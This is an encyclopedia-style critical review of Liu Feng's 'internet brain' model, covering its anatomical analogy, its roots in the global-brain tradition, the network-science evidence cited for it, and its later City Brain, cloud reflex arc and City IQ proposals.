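# Liu Feng's internet brain model

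## The claim and the ideas behind it

The internet brain is Liu Feng's model of how the internet develops. Liu, a researcher long associated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has argued since 2008 that the internet is gradually taking on the organisation of a human brain. Networked cameras and sensors act as its senses, cloud computing (storage and processing in large shared data centres) as its brain and spinal cord, and remotely controlled machines as its muscles. Liu (2017) points out in *City Brain, a New Architecture of Smart City* that people have added to the internet from many directions since 1969 without a unified plan for its structure, but he thinks it is converging on a brain anyway. In some texts he calls the result the "internet virtual brain" or "internet cloud brain".

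The fullest definition comes from Liu and Shi (2018), in *Research on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. They describe a giant system with its own vision, hearing, bodily sensation, movement and memory, plus a central and an autonomic nervous system. A neuron-like network connects people, AI programs, tools, rivers, mountains and animals within this system. Human collective intelligence and artificial intelligence together drive the system.

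Liu uses the resemblance to draw conclusions about both the internet and the brain. Liu (2015), in *Definition and Research of Internet Neurology*, quotes the 2008 paper that launched the model as saying that researchers can use the known structure of the brain to predict how the internet will develop ("note that it's not planning") and use the fast-changing internet to uncover secrets of the brain. The paper also asserted that the brain should contain an address coding system and a search engine. Liu later quoted a longer list, which predicts that experiments will also find a social network like Facebook and a routing system like Cisco's in the brain.

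The second inference needs more support than the first. Even if the forecast is right and the internet ends up with every part that a brain has, it could still have many parts that a brain lacks, and a search engine might be one of them. Neuroscientists would still have to test the claims about the brain separately.

### Liu and his collaborators

Most of Liu's papers list him at the Academy's Research Center on Fictitious Economy and Data Science in Beijing ("fictitious economy" is roughly a Chinese term for the financial economy). The 2015 paper lists him at Beijing Jiaotong University's School of Computer and Information Technology. He wrote the 2008 paper with Peng Geng and Liu Ying. Shi Yong, who works at the same research centre, joined later. In *智慧社会的产生、建设与未来，基于互联网大脑模型的研究*, a Chinese-language essay on the "smart society", Liu credits this group with more than 20 papers and a book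 on the evolution of the internet.

Liu may have come to the model from crowdsourcing. On China's "witkey" sites, a user posts a task with a cash award, and other users compete to have their solution chosen. *Crowdsourcing and Knowledge Sharing*, by Yang, Adamic and Ackerman, examines one of the largest, Taskcn, which drew 543,000 solutions to about 3,100 tasks in under two years. It reports that the founder of Witkey.com coined the word in 2005, and *Creating a Live, Public Short Message Service Corpus* (2011) credits the concept to "Liu" in the same year. *Analysis of the Relation between Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, by Liu, Shi and Li (2018), also traces the brain research to 2005, which is consistent with a link. A site where thousands of strangers work on one problem could easily suggest a collective mind. But Liu's papers on the internet brain never present witkey as its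 origin, so the connection is only a plausible guess.

### The terms from anatomy

Liu takes his vocabulary from the nervous system. The table gives the ordinary meaning of each term beside the counterpart he assigns to it.

| Term | In the body | On the internet, according to Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A nerve cell, which passes signals to other cells | An account on a social network, held by a person, an object or a program |
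| Sensory nervous system | Carries signals inward from the eyes, ears, skin and other organs | Networked cameras, microphones and sensors |
| Motor nervous system | Carries commands outward to the muscles | Remotely controlled machines, such as drones and factory equipment |
| Central nervous system | The brain and spinal cord, which process signals and issue commands | Cloud computing, with its servers, data and algorithms |
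| Autonomic nervous system | Regulates heartbeat, digestion and the like without conscious effort | On his list of parts, but with no named technology in the papers of 2017 and 2018 |
| Reflex arc | The path from a stimulus to the response | The "cloud reflex arc", from a sensor through the cloud to a device that responds |

The reflex arc is the only one of these that Liu explains at any length. It has five components: a receptor that picks up the stimulus, an afferent nerve that carries the signal in, a nerve centre, an efferent nerve that carries the command out, and an effector that acts, as in the knee-jerk. Liu's first internet example is a humidity sensor that detects coming rain and signals excavation equipment in the field to switch on its rain protection. In another, a car's sensor detects a thief and messages the owner, who runs to catch him. A physiologist would not normally call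 that a reflex, since the owner has to read the message and decide what to do. Liu uses the term for any loop of sensing, processing and response, whether or not a person has to think during it.

### What Liu drew on

Liu starts from Darwin's theory of evolution. Liu and Zhang (2012), in *从生命起源到智慧宇宙* ("From the origin of life to the intelligent universe"), read it as a law of progress from primitive to advanced and from simple to complex, and they treat the internet as a continuation of that progress. Darwin's theory does not guarantee such progress, because natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, which is often something simple. Applying the theory to the internet would require specifying what varies, what gets copied and what does the selecting.

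Liu comes closest to describing a selection mechanism in his Chinese essay, where he remarks that scientific research and commercial competition are the two wheels driving the internet forward. Competition might well act as selection, because services that users abandon die out. But he does not explain there why it should favour brain-like services over others. Liu and Zhang themselves list the forces that push life towards their predicted end state as an unsolved problem.

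They also rely on the old idea that human history is a history of extending the body with tools. Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, had made this idea famous in the 1960s, but they don't attribute it to anyone. On this view, sticks lengthened the arm and stones hardened the fist; cars and trains extended the legs, telescopes the eyes, and telephone lines the ear and mouth. Knotted cords, counting rods and the abacus extended the brain, and the electronic computer of 1946 extended it much further. Road, rail and air networks then connected the limbs, and the internet connected the brains.

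Liu and Zhang then argue more generally that if the internet's basic function is to connect human brains and not only computers, the connection itself should have a structure similar to a brain's. This doesn't follow, since a railway connects cities without having the structure of a city. Their better argument is the list of resemblances they observed: street cameras and Google's Street View as vision, sensors in China's rivers and soil as bodily sensation, and remote surgery as movement. The argument about connected brains adds little to these comparisons, which have to be judged on their own merits.

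Liu and Shi draw their biology from John Eccles, an Australian Nobel laureate who wrote on the evolution of the brain. (Their footnote cites a work by Harry Jerison instead.) They quote Eccles as saying that the brain developed from fish to reptile to mammal to human, and that a dissected human brain still shows the distinct structures of its predecessors. Liu and Shi compare these layers, one wrapped around another, to accumulated fossils, and think they suggest continuity. Giraffes grew long necks and eagles sharp eyes, but the brain kept becoming more complex, so to Liu and Shi intelligence looks like the main line of evolution. They place the internet at the end of that line, with people and the internet evolving together once organisms reach the human level.

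Liu has another reason to expect the internet to benefit neuroscience in particular. He argues in the 2015 paper that great changes in technology lead to revolutions in science. Ocean voyages showed Darwin and Wallace the diversity of life, and the Industrial Revolution prepared the way for modern physics by increasing human strength and powers of observation. Because the internet increases knowledge and intelligence, he expects the next revolution to concern the brain. The pattern is looser than he suggests. He credits the Industrial Revolution with Newton's law of gravitation, which Newton published in 1687, well before that revolution began.

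The end point comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest of the first half of the twentieth century, who called the final state of human evolution the Omega point. Liu and Shi describe it as omniscience and omnipotence, and base an ethics for artificial intelligence on it. Teilhard was also one of the first to describe humanity's communications as a single thinking system.

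### The global brain tradition

That older idea, usually called the global brain, is that people and the knowledge and communication technologies that connect them form an intelligent network for the planet. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen reviews the idea's history in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* and sorts the main contributions into organicism, encyclopedism and emergentism.

Organicists see society as a living body, in which factories digest raw materials and roads and railways carry the products like arteries. Herbert Spencer, the nineteenth-century British philosopher, worked out the comparison in detail but did not extend it to the mind. In an animal, he wrote, consciousness is concentrated in one small part, whereas in a society it is spread through the whole, and no single part can become an organ of thought. Later writers, such as James Grier Miller, had fewer reservations.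 Miller systematically listed the functions that any living system, whether an organism or a society, must perform. Heylighen objects that organicism overlooks conflict and so tends to defend the status quo. His example is the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who calmed the plebeians by telling them that the hands should not rebel against the other organs.

Encyclopedists want to gather the world's knowledge into one accessible store. In 1938, H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia with a large staff continually improving its index. Heylighen thinks Wikipedia comes close to this ideal of a world memory but falls far short of a brain that acts by itself. He faults the encyclopedists for relying too much on rational planning, because knowledge changes too fast and depends too much on context for anyone to unify it centrally.

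Teilhard's emergentism held that complexity and consciousness rise together in evolution, and that after the biosphere comes the "noosphere", a global network of thought in which humanity achieves spiritual union. Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, updated this vision in 1982 and coined the phrase "global brain". He and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress emphasised that the brain has about ten billion neurons and that the world would soon have about ten billion people. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and notes that the consensus had since moved to 100 billion neurons. He also objects, more broadly, that emergentists never explain how or why the new level of organisation will appear.

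Heylighen argues that evolution rarely produces larger cooperating wholes because free riders profit from the efforts of others, so a theory of the global brain has to identify the mechanisms that keep them in check. In the 1990s, he and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms for the web that strengthen the hyperlinks people often follow in sequence and eventually merge them into a single link, much as frequent use strengthens the connections between neurons. *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain*, a short web essay, compares hypertext with associative memory and predicts that the web, already similar to a brain in several ways, will probably become more so.

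### Where Liu's claim fits

The general claim that the internet is growing more like a brain predates 2008. Heylighen had argued in 1996 that the internet was moving to a higher level of intelligence through transitions like those of the nervous system. Liu's view falls between those of the organicists and the emergentists. He matches the parts of a society to the parts of a body, as Spencer and Miller did, and expects the whole to form without anyone building it, as Teilhard did. He has least in common with Wells, whose world brain needed an institution to create and maintain it.

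Liu adds an organ-by-organ map tied to specific technologies. Liu and colleagues call the Internet of Things (everyday objects with networked sensors) the "budding" of the sensory system, cloud computing that of the central nervous system, and drones, self-driving vehicles and automated factories that of the motor system. Liu also differs from his predecessors in giving his brain a centre. Spencer denied that a society could have a central organ of thought, and Heylighen insists that the global brain's intelligence belongs to no one part of it. Liu's Chinese essay names Alibaba, Tencent, Amazon and Google as companies whose clouds are growing into the centre. He also reasons from the internet back to the brain, inferring that the brain contains a search engine, and this inference has no counterpart in Heylighen's history.

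Liu's comparison of parts is concrete and shows where each technology belongs in the model, but it doesn't show that the parts, once connected, would do anything a brain does. Heylighen and Bollen compared processes, which gave them an algorithm to build and try out.

Liu's papers barely acknowledge the tradition. The reference lists of the 2015 paper, the City Brain paper and the 2018 paper on AI and the internet include none of the writers in Heylighen's review. Liu and Shi do cite Teilhard, but for the Omega point rather than the noosphere. In 2015 Liu wrote that researchers in the United States and elsewhere began to notice the link between the internet and brain science in 2012, but that date is about sixteen years too late. This doesn't show that he took the idea from anyone. Heylighen remarks that people have proposed the global brain independently under many names, and Liu may well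 have done the same.

The gap matters more for the argument than for credit, because the earlier writers had already run into the difficulties that Liu's version faces, above all the conflicts of interest between the parts of the supposed brain. Cloud companies compete for market share, unlike the neurons in a body. In the Chinese essay, Liu lists ownership and control of the central nervous system among the topics for future research, but does not say who should have either.

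## The first model and its diagrams, 2008 to 2015

Liu and his co-authors published the first version of the model on 23 September 2008. In his Chinese essay on the smart society, Liu gives the paper's title as 互联网进化的趋势与规律 and the outlet as Sciencepaper Online, a Chinese website where researchers can post papers quickly. Liu and Shi's ethics paper uses the title "Trends and Laws of Internet Evolution", which is a fair translation. But Liu calls the paper "Discovery and Analysis of Internet Evolution Law" in 2015, and he and his colleagues call it "Findings and Analysis on the Law of the Internet Evolution" in 2018. The 2015 and 2018 titles look like translations of a different Chinese title, so Liu may have renamed the paper or published two versions.

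The wording of the claim also changes. In the 2015 quotation, the brain has only an address coding system and a search engine, but in the City Brain paper Liu quotes the authors as claiming that the brain evolved all of the internet's functions at least tens of thousands of years ago. (Liu and colleagues repeat this almost word for word but date the claim to 2005.) Neuroscientists could look for an address system or a search engine, but they could not check "all the functions" because the list grows whenever someone launches a new kind of website. Crediting Liu with a forecast requires knowing which of these claims he made in 2008.

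The date of the first diagram is also uncertain. Liu wrote in 2015 that it appeared in the 2008 paper, but Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 article for a diagram with the same title.

### The evidence for each organ

Liu and Zhang gave their fullest account of the early evidence in a paper for a January 2012 conference in Hawaii. For sight, they cite the cameras that people began connecting to the internet in the 1990s, in homes, factories, road junctions and squares. They also cite Google's Street View, which from 2007 let someone in Asia or Europe look around Denver, Las Vegas, Miami or New York. Liu and colleagues later mistakenly called these views "real-time scenes". Google's cars photograph a street and may not return for years, so Street View is closer to a visual memory than to sight. The 2012 paper gives no separate example for hearing and uses the same evidence as for vision.

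Liu and Zhang's examples of touch are sensors in soil, air, bridges and buildings. From 2006, China's water authorities placed sensors in soil, rivers and air to measure temperature, humidity and wind speed, and used the data to decide how to prevent and respond to floods and droughts. This is probably their best example, because the sensors actually gather information about the physical world and send it to a centre that uses it.

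The examples of movement begin with office printers and copiers that people controlled over local networks in the 1980s, and continue with surgeons who operated on distant patients in the 2000s. In both cases a person decides on the movement and the network only carries the command, so the network may resemble a motor nerve, but a human brain controls it.

In Liu's model, cloud computing is the centre of the internet brain. In October 2007, Google and IBM began extending a cloud computing programme to universities, including Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Maryland. Liu and Zhang observed that office, gaming, security and financial software was moving from personal computers to giant shared servers, and argued that data from the internet's senses was going there too. Liu and colleagues also argued that sharing made economic sense, because internet companies were spending more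 and more on their own hardware and software while Google, IBM and Amazon had spare capacity. This explanation doesn't depend on comparing the internet to a brain, and it is more convincing than most of what Liu writes about why the internet evolves.

Together, though, these examples do not make one nervous system. The river sensors send data to the water authorities' data centre, Google's cameras send theirs to Google, and the surgeon controls the operating machine. In an animal, what the eyes see affects what the muscles do. Liu and Zhang give no case in which one of the internet's senses guides one of its movements through the cloud, and Liu and colleagues write only that sensors and users exchange data with the cloud "in an ideal situation". Liu's answer to this difficulty was the reflex arc, which he gave a larger role after 2015.

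The dates given for the organs also vary. Liu and Zhang trace the motor system to the printers of the 1980s, but Liu dates its foundation to 2012 in his Chinese essay, with automated factories and the industrial internet. If the motor system can have two starting dates some thirty years apart, the model puts few limits on what counts as a motor system.

### Seven laws and nineteen steps

Liu and Zhang also include a later diagram, which emphasises a central nervous system with three layers, but they do not name the layers in the text. In 2018, Liu and colleagues describe the centre as a core hardware layer, joined to an information layer, that supports the internet's other nervous systems. These are probably two of the three layers.

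Liu tried to explain what moves the internet from one diagram to the next in a short online article, *Brief of Internet evolution's seven laws* (2011). According to these laws:

- people connect their brains to the internet more and more, and come to depend on it (connection);
- they copy their brains' functions into personal spaces online (mapping);
- websites check users' identities more strictly (credit);
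- the internet organises itself like a brain (simulation);
- separate software, hardware and businesses merge (unification);
- content progresses from one dimension to three (dimension);
- and all of this carries the internet from a primitive, divided network to a unified, brain-like one (direction).

Some of these are observations that anyone could verify, such as the stricter identity checks, and Liu accepts that all seven still need testing. But the law of simulation is the model's conclusion, so it can't also be a reason to believe the model.

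Liu again denies that he is planning anything, but he writes in the same article that the internet has an ultimate goal, the full networking of human brains, and that this goal exerts a strong pull that continuously guides development. A goal can guide the people who hold it, such as a company's engineers, but if nobody holds it, something else has to guide development.

Liu and Zhang combined the history of the internet with that of life in a roadmap of 19 pictures. The first eight steps are biological: the origin of life, bacteria and blue-green algae, trilobites, fishes, amphibians, dinosaurs and other reptiles, mammals, and humans. The next six follow the internet, which begins in 1969 and has only a few functions until 1983. Bulletin boards, which date from 1978, branch out into news, e-commerce, blogs and wikis. These combine with other early applications, and the applications then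 merge further into a "quasi-neuron" structure based on personal spaces. The Internet of Things and cloud computing then begin to give the network the form of a brain.

The last five steps concern only size. The internet brain covers all the continents, then the whole Earth, the solar system, the Milky Way and finally the universe, which Liu and Zhang call the "intelligent universe". As evidence, they cite the internet's spread from a single link between two Californian computers to every continent in 42 years, and the lunar and Martian probes and two Voyager spacecraft that have since pushed its boundary outwards. They reason that, given infinite time, it will reach everywhere.

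It is hard to see how such a brain could think. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so exchanging a question and answer across it would take far longer than recorded history. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a signal sent from Earth today would never reach the most distant galaxies. Liu and Zhang list the constraints of time and space among their open questions, but they present the intelligent universe as the ultimate result of the internet's evolution.

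They also say that the roadmap fills the blank that Darwin's theory left after the appearance of humans. This blank exists only because the eight biological steps follow the single branch that leads to humans. Bacteria and fishes are still evolving, and nothing in Darwin's theory makes humans the required starting point for the next stage.

### The search for an internet in the brain

*Crossover Comparative Study on the Internet and Neurology* appeared in *Complex Systems and Complexity Science* in 2010. In the abstract, which he posted on his blog, Liu goes through the parts of the internet brain. He then reverses the comparison and promises research methods and experimental designs for finding routing, search engines, Wikipedia and IP addresses in the human brain.

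He also predicted that Americans would not fully discover the comparison between the internet and the brain as a scientific subject until 2011 at the earliest, and would then be at least four years behind. But the American neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski had already compared the two in *The net is evolving a structure not unlike the human brain*, when the internet was 37 years old, or about 2006.

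Liu seems to base the reverse claim on the idea that the brain is the finished system and the internet is catching up with it. On that view, an internet technology with no known counterpart in the brain suggests a mechanism that neuroscientists have not yet discovered. How useful this inference is depends on how literally he means each comparison.

The idea that the brain contains a search engine is easy to accept in a loose sense, since people can find one memory among many from a small cue. Later work on insects gives this some support. The Salk Institute, in *Fruit fly brains inform search engines of the future* (2017), reported that the way flies recognise similar odours offers a new approach to search algorithms. Shopping sites do a similar task when they look for products like a customer's past purchases, but the flies' method was new to computer scientists. The scientists also learned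 about computing from a brain, whereas Liu expected neuroscientists to learn about brains from search engines.

Addressing and routing are harder to defend. Each packet of data on the internet carries the numerical address of its destination, which routers use to send it onward. A nerve impulse is a brief electrical pulse that carries no address and goes wherever the nerve fibre leads. The brain can change which signals have an effect, as when a person attends to one voice in a crowd, so it may well do something that could be called routing, but showing that it has an equivalent of an IP address would require a different kind of evidence.

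Tsinghua University Press published Liu's book, *Internet Evolution*, in September 2012, and it added social networking to the list. As Liu quotes it, brain neurons should exchange short messages as people do on a microblog (a site for brief public posts, like Twitter) and have functions like adding friends and following. He admits that this is an unproven conjecture but says neuroscientists may eventually prove it. Neurons do form and lose connections, which is a little like following and unfollowing. But neuroscientists knew this well before microblogs existed, so the comparison would be useful to them only if it predicted something more.

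In March 2010, Liu ran an experiment in a classroom at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to test the idea that the brain has a search function. He wrote in 2015 that the results were in the book, but he did not describe the participants, the method or the findings, and neither the design nor the results have turned up elsewhere. The setting suggests some kind of memory task. Such a task could have shown how quickly or in what order people recall things, but it could hardly have shown that they use an index, as a search engine does, because people who simply associate one idea with the next might give the same answers.

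### Internet neurology

Liu and Shi (2014) presented the mapping in *Structure and Operation Mechanism of Internet Virtual Brain* at an international computing conference in Xi'an. The five-page paper covers the same nervous systems as the 2010 article and relates them to the Internet of Things, cloud computing and big data. Its abstract doesn't mention the experiments on the brain proposed earlier. Liu returned to those experiments a year later, when he proposed a discipline called internet neurology to study the comparison between the internet and the brain in both directions.

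Liu arranges the discipline on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from brain science to the internet and the vertical axis from physiology to psychology, which gives four branches. A fifth branch covers the area where the four overlap. He divides 16 research questions among the five branches.

| Branch | What it studies | Liu's questions, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Internet neurophysiology | The brain-like structure of the internet | Is the internet evolving towards the brain, and by what rule? What are its parts and how do they work? What new functions does neurology predict? |
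| Internet neuropsychology | Mind-like phenomena on the internet | Will the internet brain have a psychology? What would its dreams consist of? Can it take an IQ test? How do its intelligence and emotions arise? |
| Brain internet physiology | Internet-like mechanisms in the human brain | Does the brain contain social networks, search, routing and IP addresses? When did they evolve? How does the internet affect the brain's development? |
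| Brain internet psychology | The internet's effects on its users' minds | How does it change social psychology? Is a habitual craving for it inevitable? How does it affect intelligence? |
| The internet in cognitive science | The overlap of the other four | How do the internet and the brain shape each other? What is the deep reason for their resemblance? What can the comparison teach about intelligence, cognition and emotion? |

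The questions about users are the most practical. Psychologists can study craving for the internet, or the internet's effects on intelligence, without internet neurology, because neither topic depends on whether the internet resembles a brain. Researchers can't begin on the questions about dreams and emotions without a definition, since Liu does not explain what would count as a dream of the internet.

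The order of the questions is also a problem. Liu rightly begins by asking whether the internet is evolving towards the brain at all, but by the end he is asking for the "deep reason" why it does so and why the brain contains internet-like applications. He proposes no result that would answer the first question with a no and so make the later ones pointless.

### Function, structure and direction

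The mapping compares what things do. A camera takes in light, as an eye does, and a server processes information, as a brain does. But things that do the same job can have different structures. A dialysis machine cleans blood like a kidney but has none of a kidney's tissue. A mapping this general would also fit many other organised systems. A medieval kingdom's lookouts, messengers, royal court and soldiers can stand for the senses, nerves, brain and muscles, yet nobody would infer that kingdoms were turning into brains. Liu's claim is about structure, so he needs features that the internet shares with brains and that kingdoms lack.

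Measurements of networks could provide such features, and Liu cites one set in 2015. He reports that Krioukov, Kitsak and colleagues (2012), in *Network Cosmology*, found a high similarity between the internet and the brain's neural network in "development and construction". Their paper is mainly about spacetime. They studied a network whose nodes are events in an expanding universe, with two events linked if one could have influenced the other. They proved that in the long run this network grows in the same way as an existing model of complex networks.

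In that model, nodes arrive one at a time and each takes a random position on a circle. Each new node then links to a fixed number of older nodes, those with the lowest value of *n* × Δθ, where *n* is the older node's place in the order of arrival and Δθ is the angle between the two nodes. A low *n* represents popularity, because early nodes have had longer to collect links, and a small angle represents similarity. The rule therefore balances popularity against similarity. Liu's account of the internet has no explicit growth rule of this kind.

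Krioukov and colleagues compare a simulated spacetime network with three real ones: the internet, the brain, and a network of people who vouch for each other's encryption keys. In all of them the share of nodes that have *k* links falls roughly as 1/*k*², so nodes with 20 links are about a quarter as common as nodes with 10. They differ in clustering, which measures how often two neighbours of a node also link to each other. Average clustering is 0.82 for the simulated spacetime, 0.61 for the internet, 0.48 for the encryption-key network and 0.16 for the brain. All of these are far higher than in a random network of similar size, but by this measure the internet is closer to spacetime than to the brain.

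The internet's links in this study are business relations between the organisations that run parts of it. The brain's links join small regions whose activity rose and fell together while a person lay at rest in a scanner, so the data don't describe wiring either. The internet's exponent is about 2.1 and, as Krioukov and colleagues note, stable over time, so it can't be evidence that the internet is becoming more like a brain.

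Liu had some grounds for his reading. CBS News, in *Universe grows like a giant brain*, quotes Krioukov as saying that natural growth dynamics are the same for the internet, the brain and social networks. But in the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Human Brain, Internet, and Cosmology* (2012), Krioukov says, "By no means do we claim that the universe is a global brain". The same caution has to apply to Liu and Zhang's account of the internet, because if this pattern of growth were enough to make something a developing brain, the universe would be one too.

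The other finding Liu cites came from researchers at the University of Basel in February 2015. He reports that neurons in the human brain connect like a social network, in which each cell has many links but strong ones only to the few cells most like it, though the study was done in mice. According to *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike*, the strong connections in the mouse's visual cortex joined neurons that responded to the most similar visual stimuli. Later work on ferrets found that the combined weight of all the connections active at the same moment determined what a neuron responded to, and that the strong ones alone did not predict it. The mouse result is a little like friendship, in that similar cells have closer ties, but it is not evidence for the messaging and following that Liu had conjectured.

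Liu's reference list also includes a 2010 paper by Richard Thompson and Larry Swanson. Its title reports support for a "network over hierarchical model" of the brain. Liu doesn't discuss the paper, although a network model fits poorly with a diagram that gives the internet brain a centre.

Liu and Zhang took the move from personal computers to shared servers as a sign that a central nervous system was forming. A few decades earlier, computing had moved the other way, as personal computers took over work that people had done on terminals connected to a central mainframe. Someone who extended that trend in 1985 would have expected the centre to disappear. To predict that the internet will end up structured like a brain, Liu needs to identify something that keeps it moving in that direction when costs or technology change. An embryo reliably grows a brain because it inherits genes from parents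 who had one, but Liu names nothing that could do the same for the internet.

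## The reworked model and the City Brain, 2015 to 2018

Liu's early diagrams gave the internet a full set of organs but did not explain how they would work together. After 2015 he concentrated on two parts that could connect them. One is "Big SNS" (big social network), in which people, objects and programs all hold accounts. The other is the cloud reflex arc, which leads from a stimulus through the cloud to a response. Neither was entirely new. Liu wrote in 2015 that his 2010 article had already described virtual neurons and a reflex arc, and that the 2012 book discussed the arc in depth. By 2017 he was calling them the two most important factors in building a smart city, supported by cloud computing, big data and the Internet of Things.

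The formal definition that Liu and Shi gave in 2018 includes both the neuron-like network, which links the internet brain to the outside world, and the reflex arc, through which it recognises, judges, decides and acts. But they also include in the definition the claim they need to prove, that this system forms as the internet evolves towards a high similarity to the human brain.

### Accounts for everything

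Big SNS extends the ordinary social network. Liu expects every building, car, scenic spot, shopping mall and electrical appliance to have an account, post its current state automatically and exchange messages with people and other objects. Liu's Chinese essay adds intelligent programs to the list. In a city, this is supposed to solve the familiar problem of departments running their own information systems and sharing little with each other. If street lamps, buses and hospitals were all on one network, any of them could in principle communicate with any other.

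Opening the accounts would be easier than setting rules for them. A hospital on the same network as a street lamp would still have to decide which messages to accept and what to reveal about its patients. Liu describes what would belong to the network but leaves the functions, permissions and connections of these "neurons" to future work. The comparison with neurons is also strained, because it puts a lamp, which has very little to report, on the same level as a person, who has a whole brain.

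### Places for the newer technologies

Liu also added technologies that had become prominent since the first diagram. In the model, the industrial internet (networked factory machinery) belongs to the motor system, and mobile networks add new types of nerve fibre. Edge computing, in which devices do part of the processing instead of sending everything to the cloud, is the growth of the nerve endings. Big data is the valuable information that all the nervous systems carry and accumulate, rather than an organ. Artificial intelligence, which Liu calls the "catalyst and soul" of the smart city, is in the cloud's algorithms, the neural network and the nerve endings.

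The boundaries between the model's parts are loose. Drones and self-driving vehicles appear under the Internet of Things in one paragraph of the City Brain paper and under the industrial internet in another. Liu and colleagues list virtual reality among the technologies they mean to place but never assign it to an organ.

Edge computing is a more serious difficulty. When computing moved into shared data centres, Liu took it as a sign that the internet was growing a central nervous system. Edge computing moves some of that work back out to the devices, and he takes this as a sign of growth too. If moves towards the centre and away from it both count as signs of a developing brain, neither is much evidence that one is developing.

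Liu and colleagues proposed something closer to an experiment, a miniature internet brain inside a supercomputer. It would contain a small social network, encyclopaedia and search engine, connected to a laboratory's sensors and moving devices. Researchers would run the system to generate data, apply machine learning to that data, operate the system through its neuron accounts and watch for signs of intelligence. They would choose what to imitate from a regularly revised library of successful applications, such as Google, Facebook, Amazon and Wikipedia.

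Such a machine could help to show whether the parts do more together than they do separately, which no diagram can show. This would require a comparison, such as running the same learning algorithms on the same data without the social network. Liu and colleagues propose no comparison and report no results.

### The nine reflex arcs

Liu sorts cloud reflex arcs into nine types by what starts them and what responds. A sensor, a person or a program can start an arc, and a device, a person or a program can respond. He gives an example of each type.

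| Start | Device responds | Person responds | Program responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Heat and gas sensors detect a fire; a robot sprays water | The same sensors detect it; the fire brigade sends firefighters | The same sensors detect it; a program judges the danger and whether to report it |
| Person | A watchman sees flames and presses an alarm; the robot sprays water | The watchman presses the alarm; the fire brigade comes | The watchman presses the alarm; the program judges the danger |
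| Program | A monitoring program finds a data centre's storage full; a spare device starts up | The program finds the storage full; staff get a message and start the spare device | The program finds the storage full; a maintenance program stops writing data |

In the first cell, a temperature sensor detects that a room has passed a set temperature, and a gas sensor detects rising carbon dioxide. An alarm goes over the internet to a server, which commands the building's fire-fighting robot to turn its water gun on the fire. If the server alerts the fire brigade instead, the arc belongs in the next cell to the right. If a watchman notices the fire before the sensors do, it belongs in the row below.

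Liu labels the arcs with letters that refer to a diagram, but two of the nine labels do not fit the scheme he seems to have intended. In that scheme, A, B and C are the sensor, person and program where an arc starts, and D, E and F are the program, person and device where it ends. The arc from sensor to person should then be A to E, but he has A to B, and the arc from program to device should be C to F, but he has D to F. The descriptions are clear, so these errors do not affect the grid.

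The right-hand column is a bigger problem for the grid. Its arc ends when the program has judged the danger, and that judgement has to start another arc, to the robot or the fire brigade, before the fire can be put out. Liu defines the arc as a "complete intelligent reaction chain", but some of the nine types are only links in a longer chain.

Liu routes all nine of his examples through a server, though he expects edge computing to make the sensors and devices faster and more intelligent. Some responses don't need a server. An ordinary sprinkler opens when heat breaks a small bulb or melts a metal link, so it works even when the internet is down. The knee-jerk reflex similarly runs through the spinal cord without first going through the brain. The cloud is more useful when the response depends on information from elsewhere, as when a robot has to cross a city to reach a fire. In the Chinese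 essay, Liu names choosing the best path, through both the network and the streets, as a research problem for graph theory.

### From forecast to plan

In the City Brain, Liu applies his model to a single city. He traces the smart city to a speech that Sam Palmisano, the head of IBM, gave in New York in November 2008, and complains that the projects that followed had no clear concept, overall design or common standard of evaluation. To fix this, he proposes giving the city the organs of the internet brain, joined by Big SNS and served by reflex arcs. Each City Brain is part of the internet brain, and the brains of different cities overlap because one city's servers may be located in another.

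In 2008, Liu had insisted that he was predicting the internet's development, not planning it, but in 2017 he criticised cities for planning too little and gave them a list of nine things to build. The advice could be good even if the forecast is wrong, because sharing data between departments is useful whether or not the result resembles a brain. But a city that officials deliberately modelled on a nervous system does not show that the internet would develop into one without planning. In his Chinese essay, Liu nevertheless presents Shanghai's January 2018 plan, which uses the terms "nerve endings" and "neurons", as recent progress of the brain-like internet.

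### City IQ

Liu proposed to measure this progress with a "City IQ", which rates a city's network and its reflex arcs. There are four measures of the network:

- stability, which he would judge by the system's annual failure rate (his table has "completeness" instead);
- uniformity, or how many separate smart-city systems the city runs and whether it has set up a Big SNS;
- coverage, the percentage of residents, businesses, government agencies and equipment that have joined the network;
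- activeness, or how much those members exchange information.

Liu lists 12 services for the reflex arcs: security, finance, traffic, logistics, energy, education, community, medicine, tourism, retail, agricultural trade and environmental protection. Each has one entry for response speed and one for stability. The network measures bring the total to 28 entries, and Liu leaves room for more. He mentions a future annual ranking but gives no weights, formula for combining the entries or score for any city. At this stage City IQ is a list of things to measure, and nobody could use it to compare the intelligence of cities.

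Liu chose these measures because he wanted a scale that does not depend on a city's size. Coverage meets that aim because it is a percentage, but a large city will usually run more separate systems than a small one. The scale also does not measure whether a response was correct, so a fire system that quickly and reliably sent the brigade to the wrong building could still score well on speed and stability. Liu criticizes existing standards for being too far removed from what citizens need, but he does not propose consulting citizens.

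Wu Zhiqiang, an urban planner at Tongji University in Shanghai, had already used the name with Pan and other colleagues in *The City Intelligence Quotient (City IQ) Evaluation System* (2016). They examined 38 systems for rating intelligent cities, which universities, governments and businesses had produced between 1995 and 2015, and then built their own. They found that only 17 of the 38 had a complete set of first-, second- and third-level indicators. Liu does not cite their work, and his scale also lacks a complete set because its network measures have no third level.

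### Wang Jian's City Brain in Hangzhou

The best-known City Brain came from Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, not from Liu. Wang proposed it for Hangzhou in April 2016 and became its chief architect. According to the *Chongqing Daily* (2020), the original reason was Hangzhou's traffic congestion, which in 2014 was the second worst in the country. The first traffic module went into use on a road in the city's Xiaoshan district in September 2016.

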